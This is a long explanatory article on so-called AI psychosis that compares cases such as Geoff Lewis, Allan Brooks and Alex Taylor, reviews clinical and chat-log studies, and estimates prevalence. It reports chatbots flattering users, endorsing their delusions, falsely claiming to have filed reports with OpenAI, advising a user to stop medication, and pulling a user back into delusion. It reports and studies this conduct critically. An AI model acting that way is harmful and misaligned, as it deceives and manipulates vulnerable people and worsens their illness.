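Even with a complete transcript, people disagreed about Brooks's condition. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it for the *Times* saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputed that cannabis contributed. His therapist, who had met him, did not think he was psychotic.

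### The cases side by side

| Person | Main belief | Did the belief come before heavy chatbot use? | Psychiatric history | Evidence open to outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kat's husband | He was a chosen one with secret knowledge | No, as far as his wife could tell | None reported | Wife's account | Separated; she cut off contact |
| Eugene Torres | He lived in a simulation and could escape it | No sign of it | None of psychosis, by his and his mother's account | His account and chat excerpts | Took up a mission to protect ChatGPT |
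| Alex Taylor | OpenAI had killed a conscious being, Juliet | No sign of it | Serious long-term illness | Chat logs, police video, father's account | Police shot him dead |
| Man with the garden project | He had created a sentient AI and had to save the world | No, according to his wife | None, according to his wife | Wife's account | Doctors committed him |
| Man with the new job | The world was in danger and he had to save it | No, by his account | None, by his account | His account | Entered hospital voluntarily |
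| Woman writing an e-book | She was a prophet and healer | No, according to friends | Bipolar disorder | Friends' accounts | Closed her business; still unwell in June 2025 |
| Copilot user | He had a romance with the chatbot, along with other delusions | Unclear | Schizophrenia | Friends' accounts and chat logs | Jail, then a mental health facility |
| Allan Brooks | His formula could change or save the world | No | None | Full transcript, studied by Adler and the *Times* | Recovered after about three weeks; later sued |
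| Geoff Lewis | A hidden system had targeted him and killed twelve people | Yes, by his account | Not publicly known | Video, posts and eight screenshots | Unknown; still runs Bedrock |

Lewis is the only person in the table who said he held the belief before discussing it with ChatGPT. This difference may partly reflect who gave each account. A wife dates her husband's delusion from when he starts behaving strangely, while someone who still believes in a conspiracy dates it from when he thinks the conspiracy began. If Kat's husband had described his own case, he might have said that he had always sensed the truth. Still, the dates are a reason to be cautious about equating Lewis's case with that of Brooks, whose formula did not exist until he and ChatGPT began discussing it.

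The people in the other cases also tended to begin with practical tasks, such as spreadsheets, a novel or a garden. Morrin and his colleagues saw the same shift from practical use to fixation in some of their 17 cases. Lewis said only that he had long used GPT in pursuit of truth, so nobody outside his circle knows whether his use changed in this way.

### What Lewis's case has in common with the others

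Like many of the people above, Lewis said he knew something important that others could not see, and believed that powerful forces did not want it known. This fits one of the three themes that Morrin's team identified, spiritual awakenings and hidden truths. The other two are a sentient or godlike AI and romantic attachment to an AI. This similarity alone is weak evidence of a chatbot's influence, because people claimed secret knowledge long before computers. Klee told KQED that religious scholars made much the same point to him about prophets.

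The similarity in vocabulary is more specific. Lewis spoke of signals, mirrors and containment. In messages that Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues quote, ChatGPT told Taylor to "ruin their signal" and called him "the fury no lattice can contain". It told Torres that the world had been built to "contain" him. It told a woman in Futurism's first June report that it was a "soul-training mirror".

In the *Times* article, ChatGPT also told Torres that it had done the same to 12 other people, and that "none fully survived the loop". A month later, Lewis said that his system had extinguished 12 lives. This may be a coincidence, since 12 is a common number in stories and scripture, or Lewis may have read the article. ChatGPT may also have given him a similar line, which someone with access to his chat logs could check.

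Lewis's case most resembles those of Brooks and Taylor in that all three users believed ChatGPT had access to something inside OpenAI, and an outsider could show that it did not. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had filed reports with OpenAI, which it could not do. Adler writes that Taylor believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, which was also impossible. Lewis received what looked like a sealed record from the model's own archive.

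Klee's coder, Brooks and Lewis also asked whether they were all right. Brooks asked repeatedly, and Lewis asked ChatGPT whether it had found "semantic instability or pathology" in the actor's output. They may have wanted reassurance, or may have had doubts that a more honest answer would have strengthened.

### Where his case differs

None of the others had Lewis's wealth or professional standing. It is hard to know whether these helped or harmed him. Money buys good medical care and time away from work, but the employees and founders who depend on a rich man may hesitate to contradict him. His standing certainly affected the coverage. Reporters knew about Taylor because he died, and about Kat's husband because Kat spoke to Klee. They knew about Lewis because he was already prominent and posted under his own name.

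Because Lewis had a stake in OpenAI, his criticism of people who doubted his sanity was more surprising than the same criticism from an accountant with a monthly subscription would have been. His stake also gave readers a reason to take his praise of GPT seriously, but it gave him no special knowledge of the model. Investors see revenue figures and product plans, and would not ordinarily have access to a record of what a model had "sealed".

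The bigger difference is that less evidence about Lewis's case is public. He has given no interview about the posts, and no relative or friend has publicly described what happened before or after them. Brooks's case shows how much Lewis's eight screenshots could leave out. A selection of Brooks's most exciting exchanges about mathematics would have shown what he believed, but it would have omitted his requests for a reality check and ChatGPT's false claims that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI.

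### Was Lewis the first high achiever?

Spero called the episode the first time "AI-induced psychosis" had affected a well-respected, high-achieving person. This claim assumes that Lewis had a psychosis, that AI induced it, and that the same thing had not happened earlier to anyone of similar standing. The first two assumptions are unproven, and Spero had no way to check the third.

The earlier reports may have included prominent people, such as a surgeon or a chief executive. Most of the people in them were anonymous, and journalists often leave out an occupation that could identify someone. Families with a reputation to protect also have good reasons not to call a reporter. The named cases do not support the idea that only marginal people had been at risk, since Torres was an accountant.

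The broader phenomenon also predates Lewis's posts. The timeline in *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* includes the man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after a chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. It also lists a September 2024 post in which Yudkowsky asked why the "LLM whisperers" he saw on Twitter, enthusiasts skilled at getting unusual text from language models, all appeared to be insane. His post was a jibe, but it shows that people were already making such remarks about sophisticated users.

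Spero's claim holds up in a narrower form, since none of the people named in the main reports before 15 July 2025 was as prominent in business as Lewis. A later ranking of famous cases would be harder to make because people now use the term so loosely. In October 2026, for example, Elon Musk said he had "a little bit of cyber psychosis", according to The A.V. Club.

### A common source, or selection by reporters?

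The way reporters found and quoted these cases could account for some of their similarity. In its articles, Futurism asked readers to get in touch if they or a loved one had struggled after using a chatbot. People who recognised their own experience in the first article were the most likely to answer, so the second would tend to contain similar stories. Journalists also quote the strangest lines from a transcript and leave out routine exchanges. The 17 cases that Morrin's team studied came from the news, so they were subject to the same selection.

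But Taylor could not have picked up the style of his exchanges with ChatGPT from *Rolling Stone* or Futurism, because they took place in April 2025 or earlier, before either outlet had published anything on the subject. Some people had also complained without any journalist's help. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a woman told the US Federal Trade Commission in March that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" after ChatGPT told him to stop his medication. Hers was one of seven complaints to the agency that linked chatbots to delusions or paranoia.

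The experiments by David RSD and Futurism's reporters used terms from Lewis's posts, so they show that the style is easy to continue, but not that ChatGPT would have started it. The Stanford evaluation *DelusionEval* has a similar limit. It replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported harm, so the models were continuing conversations that had already gone wrong.

Other companies' models can write in a mystical style too. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that when researchers in New York and London posed as a user with symptoms of psychosis, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, told them that "Thursdays leak because they're watercolor gods". This has the same portentous tone as Lewis's screenshots but none of their key words. Many models may therefore write cryptically for a user who seems to want it, while the talk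 of mirrors and signals could be more particular to ChatGPT in 2025.

The best explanation for the shared vocabulary is that it came from the model, and selection probably explains much of the impression that such cases were everywhere. Neither explanation shows whether the people were already becoming ill. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots drive people to psychosis or just attract people who are already psychotic, and ChatGPT could have supplied the same words in either case. A better test of the vocabulary would count words such as "recursion" in a random sample of long chats and record whether the user or the chatbot introduced them.

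### Later cases and the courts

Since Lewis's posts, more people have described their experiences under their own names. Brooks now speaks publicly, and Michigan Public reports on a support group for people with similar experiences. CBS News interviewed Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, who went to a beach in April 2025 to meet a soulmate who never came. Unlike Lewis's theory, her belief led to a prediction that could plainly fail, and it did so on a particular evening.

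Lawsuits also provide a record of such cases, because plaintiffs quote their chat logs at length. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Brooks, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years and then, without warning, began to manipulate him into delusions. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

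Michael Lines sued in July 2026. He alleges that weeks of conversation with ChatGPT convinced him first that he was Jesus, and later that the chatbot was God and that he should kill himself. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show that ChatGPT persisted after he said he was worried that he was delusional. He also alleges that it tried to draw him back into the delusion when he resumed the chats days after nearly dying. These are one side's claims, and a plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, much as Lewis chose his screenshots. Unlike in Lewis's case, OpenAI can answer in court with the rest of the conversation. If any of these suits reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the company may also have to disclose internal tests and complaints that no individual user could obtain.

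## Does research show that chatbots cause delusions?

Research published since July 2025 suggests that chatbots probably reinforce delusions in some people who are already ill or becoming ill, but it has not settled whether a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional. Nobody has yet run a study that could separate the chatbot's effect from those of lost sleep, drugs or an illness already developing.

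### What researchers knew in July 2025

When Lewis posted his video, psychiatrists had Østergaard's 2023 hypothesis and a growing number of news stories, but almost no research on patients. Futurism cited a Stanford study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), which Jared Moore, Declan Grabb and colleagues had posted in April. The researchers set out what a good relationship between therapist and client requires, then tested whether GPT-4o and other models met those standards. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. They also encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers thought probably resulted from sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same problems.

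This was good evidence about what a chatbot might write to a deluded person. But the researchers didn't study patients, so they could not show that such replies made anyone worse. It is also unclear what a better reply would have achieved, since Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work either.

### The patient who wanted to reach her brother

*You're Not Crazy*, a case report from the University of California, San Francisco, was one of the first detailed clinical accounts of delusions linked to chatbot use. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) knew of only one earlier report in the psychiatric literature, about a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The bromide poisoned that patient, and the chatbot's only role was to give bad advice. Their own patient, whom they call Ms. A, became delusional while talking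 with a chatbot.

Ms. A was 26 and worked in medicine. She had depression, an anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. She had never been manic or psychotic. She had worked with language models, though not chatbots, and understood well how they work.

She first used GPT-4o after an on-call period that left her with what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit". She gave it mundane tasks, but also asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had made an AI copy of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. It also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and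 told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated, talked very fast and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs. The delusions disappeared and she went home after seven days. Her doctors diagnosed "unspecified psychosis" but had not ruled out bipolar disorder.

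Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in touch with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that these delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

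Before both episodes, Ms. A had lost sleep and taken a stimulant and an antidepressant, each of which, like lost sleep, can contribute to mania in a vulnerable person. She had an encouraging chatbot only before the first. She could evidently become delusional without much encouragement, although the first episode may have made the second more likely. Pierre and colleagues still conclude from the logs that ChatGPT helped form the original delusion and was not merely its subject, as a television might be. That seems right, but she had introduced the idea of a hidden AI brother herself.

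### Other case reports

Later reports have the same difficulty to varying degrees. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to a British emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but, as the title indicates, they attributed the episode itself to a drug.

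*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case with clearer dates. A 19-year-old man believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After his diagnosis and six weeks of treatment, which brought limited improvement, his doctors learned that he had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot use cannot have started his illness, but it may have made the illness harder to treat.

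The youngest patient is a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that the chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also been ill for a week with cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia, and she arrived with a mild fever and a fast pulse. Fever and fluctuating confusion can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, so her doctors ordered extensive tests.

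Østergaard's student, who thought he could protect Europe from tariffs, is still a more likely case of psychosis triggered by a chatbot, because his doctors could rule out the most obvious other causes. But doctors choose which patients to write about, and they are more likely to choose one with a striking transcript. A few dozen such reports would show that these cases exist, but not how common they are.

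### Searching hospital records

Researchers can reduce that bias by searching the records of everyone a hospital treats. Østergaard and two colleagues did this in Denmark with records from nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). They searched doctors' notes for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings such as "ChatJPT". PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. The most common possible harm was worsened delusions, in 11 cases.

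The 126 patients are about 0.2% of those screened, but far more must have been using chatbots. Presumably most doctors had not asked about it or had not written down the answer. Aarhus University's *New research* therefore describes the cases as "only the tip of the iceberg". It also reports a clear rise over time in notes about potential harm. Patients may have been coming to more harm, but chatbot use was also growing, and doctors who had read the news stories were more likely to ask about it. Østergaard thinks the evidence is good enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is reasonable as medical advice, because a doctor can recommend caution before anyone has proved a cause.

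The largest American study came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there began it after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The results appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026, and Dolan reported them on 23 October.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and read those patients' notes. This left 73 people, whom they divided into three groups. In 28 cases, which the researchers called "AI psychosis", chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis. Another 28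 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of patients with delusions about AI and 18% of the harmless users. With only 28 cases, chance alone makes the 61% imprecise, and the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

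### What the 61% cannot show

The figure means that 61% of these cases were first episodes. It doesn't show how likely first-episode patients were to be harmed by a chatbot, or whether their risk was higher than that of longer-term patients. If 1,700 first-episode patients and 1,100 longer-term patients had used chatbots, for example, 17 and 11 cases would be a risk of 1% in each group. Nobody knows the real numbers of users, because the notes usually don't mention chatbots.

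The comparison with the other two groups helps, but doctors might record more chatbot trouble in first episodes for ordinary reasons. They ask newly psychotic patients in detail about the previous few weeks, while a patient the clinic has treated for ten years may get a routine review. First-episode patients are also often young, and young people probably use chatbots more.

People who have a first episode of psychosis may have been unwell before it. Of the 28 patients, 24 had already received outpatient treatment, 25 had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Much of this care might have been for depression or anxiety.

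Bergson and colleagues classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" in 18 cases, meaning that it had worsened existing or emerging symptoms, and as the object of the delusion in six. They classed it as a "catalyst", meaning that it had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three. One case fitted none of their categories. They based these judgements on doctors' notes and used a scheme that nobody has validated clinically, but the results suggest that chatbots worsen symptoms more often than they bring on new ones.

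In 24 of the 28 cases, doctors recorded the interaction after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is consistent with the model's sycophancy doing harm, but most cases would probably have fallen in that period anyway, because it made up more than half of the study and many more people were using ChatGPT by then. Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation.

### Nineteen people's chats

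Medical notes rarely include patients' conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses chat logs from the 19 users discussed earlier in connection with sycophancy. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the messages whose model the researchers could identify came from chats with GPT-4o.

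The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. They gave Gemini each message along with the three before it, and it scored how well each code fitted the message from 0 to 10. The researchers counted messages that scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

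By this method, chatbots endorsed a delusion in about 29% of their messages, and users in about 15% of theirs. Chatbots praised or encouraged the user in 65% of messages and attached grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. Moore and colleagues put overall sycophancy at "more than 80%" in their introduction but "more than 70%" with their main results, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

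The labels are also far from perfect. When the researchers checked 560 messages, they agreed with Gemini 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.57 with Gemini and 0.61 with one another. Gemini tended to apply labels too often. It labelled 12 of the checked messages as endorsing a delusion, and the majority of human readers agreed with 9 of those labels. The true figure may therefore be somewhat below 29%, though even a quarter of several hundred messages would be a lot for someone losing touch with reality to read.

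The researchers' summaries of individual logs give more detail about how beliefs formed. One user came to believe they could see into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, and decided to notify space agencies. Another started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a living version of a character. A third showed the chatbot articles that cast doubt on its supposed sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having found "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

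The sample is heavily biased, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. The participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred some of the others. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 users in the sample had delusional conversations. They had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots for as long and stayed well, and they lacked diagnoses for most participants.

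### Who leads whom?

Because the logs preserve the order of the messages, Mehta and colleagues could test whether the chatbots were only echoing these users. They fitted two statistical models to the same chats. In one, the user's delusional messages make the chatbot's more likely, but the chatbot has no effect on the user. In the other, the influence runs both ways. The two-way model fitted much better. Users' delusional messages had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on users, but this faded quickly, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger.

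This is evidence of what statisticians call Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. One series can do this without causing the other. For example, a flash of lightning reliably comes before thunder and so helps to predict it, but the electrical discharge produces both the flash and the sound.

Something similar could happen in a chat. A user who is becoming manic might hint at a delusion in a message that Gemini does not label as delusional. The chatbot then states the idea outright, and the user agrees. In the data, the chatbot would appear to have introduced the delusion, although the user's illness was driving both messages. Mehta and colleagues accept that unmeasured causes could distort their model's results. They consider an experiment the best test, but think it would be unethical to manipulate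 a chatbot's behaviour towards people at risk of delusions.

### The papers on mechanism

Several papers from 2026 propose explanations for how a chatbot could produce or sustain a delusion. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot copies the user's way of writing, tailors the content to the user's history and ideas, and approves of what the user says. There is some evidence for each of these. In one set of 1,319 conversations, for instance, GPT-4o adapted to the user's language almost immediately, while users moved towards the chatbot's language more gradually.

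Augustin and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which flattery was the main way the chatbot distorted users' view of reality. The next was false precision, which means giving specific answers to questions that nobody could answer. An entry number for a sealed file would be an example. But Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis, and no study has tested whether the three ingredients together produce delusions.

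They distinguish between two groups of users. People with psychotic illnesses often jump to conclusions and see intentions where there are none, and a chatbot could exploit both habits. Previously healthy people might be vulnerable because of something much more common, such as a preference for evidence that supports what they already think. If so, research on schizophrenia may be a poor guide to their cases.

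Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, offer a similar provisional account, in which the user's vulnerability combines with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. *Technological folie à deux* includes a simulation of this process, in which a simulated user begins by saying that colleagues left them out of a lunch and that it feels deliberate. The user and the chatbot both become more paranoid as the conversation continues. But the researchers had given the simulated user biases that favoured this outcome, and another language model scored the paranoia, so the result shows little more than that the mechanism is possible.

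In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) blame training that rewards warm replies. They also review evidence that chatbots can help, including a national randomised trial in which a specially trained chatbot reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. A chatbot's effect on mental health evidently depends on its design and what people use it for.

Researchers know less than the number of papers might suggest. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* screened 3,137 articles and kept 119, many of them conceptual or based on invented patients. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concludes that the evidence on psychosis can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause it or even make it worse. That is a fair description of the research as a whole, but it is too strict about worsening,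 at least for individual patients such as Ms. A, whose doctors could read the chatbot's replies.

### How common is it?

The most quoted number comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", as did 0.01% of messages. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. 0.07% of that is 560,000 people a week, the figure The Decoder published.

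The multiplication is correct, but the result is uncertain because OpenAI was looking for something rare. If 500 of a million users show real signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 80% of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, it adds about 300 false alarms. The total is about 700, or 0.07% of users, and more than two in five of those flagged show no real signs of either. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI warned that it had to accept some false positives and that its estimates might change materially.

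Even a perfect count would not establish cause, because people with psychosis use ChatGPT too, and some of them will write about their delusions. If 0.4% of adults have a psychotic illness at any time, and they are as likely as anyone else to use ChatGPT, then 3.2 million of its 800 million users would have one even if the chatbot had made no one ill. That is nearly six times OpenAI's figure. To find an effect, researchers would need a comparison rate that OpenAI did not have, such as the rate of new psychosis among similar people who don't use chatbots.

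The psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. He did not tell them the topic beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to answer. By "close" he meant the readers themselves, their family, their co-workers and their hundred closest friends. He took this to be about 150 people for each of the 4,156 readers who replied, or 623,400 in total. Readers reported 77 cases, about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for about a year, he rounded this to 1 in 10,000 people a year.

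Alexander then sorted the 60 cases that readers had described clearly and seemed relevant. In 19 of them the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 the person had some other risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16, the person had taken up odd ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. Only six people had no known risk factor and had become fully psychotic. On that basis he put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year.

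He tested the method by also asking how many people close to the readers were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers nearly matched the known rates. This supports his guess of 150 people, but it doesn't show that readers can recognise psychosis, which people often hide from friends. His readers are also richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people. The strict estimate depends on six second-hand descriptions that mention no risk factors, and a psychiatrist who interviewed those six people might well find some.

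| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records, via PsyPost and Fortune | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Delusions that chatbot use may have worsened | About 1 in 4,900 |
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 patients in mental health care | Psychosis that chatbot use apparently worsened | About 1 in 7,700 over 40 months |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's weekly users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | About 1 in 1,400 in a week |
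| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | People close to the blog's readers | Anything a reader considered AI psychosis | About 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | The same people | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | About 1 in 100,000 a year |

The rates cover different populations and periods, so they cannot confirm one another. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, and it is close to OpenAI's 0.01%, but they counted patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted messages. The estimates do suggest that serious cases linked to chatbots are rare, though with hundreds of millions of users, even the strict rate would mean thousands of people a year.

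### The argument that chatbots cause delusions

People who think chatbots cause delusions can point to conversations in which the chatbot supplied the false idea. The user who thought they could see the future had started from the chatbot's mistake about physics. They can also point to patients with no known history who became ill during weeks of heavy use and got better afterwards. Another precedent is folie à deux, in which one person takes on another's delusion. The second person is often isolated and hears little except the first person's beliefs, and Alexander notes that separating the two is usually enough for a cure. Someone who talks mainly to an agreeable chatbot is in a similar position.

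Sceptics reply that "no known history" often means that nobody took a careful one. Pierre and colleagues list what a journalist could miss, including mild undiagnosed illness, recent trauma, cannabis, heavy caffeine use and a family history of psychosis. Recovery after stopping the chatbot is also ambiguous evidence, because patients usually start sleeping and taking medication at about the same time. The comparison with folie à deux may be weaker evidence than it seems, too. Alexander expects the second person to believe the delusion in a fairly normal way, much as people believe an honest mistake, and usually without hallucinations or disordered speech, so a chatbot could mislead many people like this and still cause very little psychosis.

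### The argument for coincidence, or for worsening

The opposing view is that chatbots mostly change the content of ill people's delusions, as earlier machines did. Most of the cases that researchers have classified involve prior symptoms or risk factors. In Alexander's 60 cases, 38 people had a psychotic illness or another risk factor, and Bergson and colleagues thought the chatbot had worsened existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of their 28. If chatbots only change the content of delusions, the number of people with psychosis should stay the same.

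As with Lewis's screenshots, coincidence can explain why a newly ill person was using a chatbot, but not what the chatbot wrote. A person's risk factors for psychosis also don't rule out an effect from the chatbot. Many vulnerable people never become psychotic, and if a chatbot brings on illness in someone who would have stayed well for another ten years, it has harmed them. Making an existing illness worse is also an effect, and the person can lose their job or die as a result.

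Lack of sleep is the most difficult part of the dispute because it can be both a rival explanation and part of the chatbot's effect. Alexander suggests a loop in which a delusion makes someone excited, the excitement keeps them awake, and the lack of sleep makes them more delusional. A chatbot that is available at any hour could help keep the loop going. Ms. A's case fits both possibilities, since she had lost 36 hours of sleep before she opened ChatGPT and then stayed up another night talking to it.

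The evidence that chatbots worsen existing mental illness is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make healthy people psychotic. The evidence for healthy people consists of three patients at Vanderbilt, six people in a blog survey and a few case reports, and a more thorough history might show that some of them were not healthy beforehand. The true number of such cases is unlikely to be zero, given how many people use chatbots and for how long, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

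### A study that could decide

Researchers cannot ethically give people a chatbot that encourages delusions, but they could test a less sycophantic one. A company that has developed such a model could give it to a random half of its users first and to everyone else some months later, so nobody would get anything worse than the existing product. With users' consent, researchers could then check health records for new diagnoses of psychosis in the two groups. Because the groups would be chosen at random, differences in sleep, drug use and family history should balance out.

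Such a trial would have to be very large. By the rough calculation earlier, about 50 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. If the older model added another 10 and the new one added none, a year-long trial would need about 860,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the older model added only one, in line with Alexander's strict estimate, the trial would need nearly 80 million people in each group, and only a few companies have that many users.

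A trial among people already receiving care for psychosis could be much smaller, because relapses are common. If 30% of patients would normally relapse during the study and a safer chatbot cut this to 25%, about 1,250 patients in each group would be enough. Such a trial would show whether chatbots worsen an existing illness, but not whether they can start one.

Without a trial, researchers could still follow a large group of people from before any of them became ill, recording their chatbot use, sleep and drug use. Bergson and colleagues want future studies to follow patients over time and include their chat logs, which would show whether the first signs of illness came before or after the heavy use. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 also offers a natural experiment, since millions of people moved to a less agreeable model at almost the same time. If GPT-4o had been causing psychosis,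 new cases among its heaviest users should have fallen soon afterwards. To check, researchers would need OpenAI's records of who used which model and for how long. Moore and colleagues have asked AI companies to give independent researchers and public health authorities anonymised data on harmful and borderline conversations.
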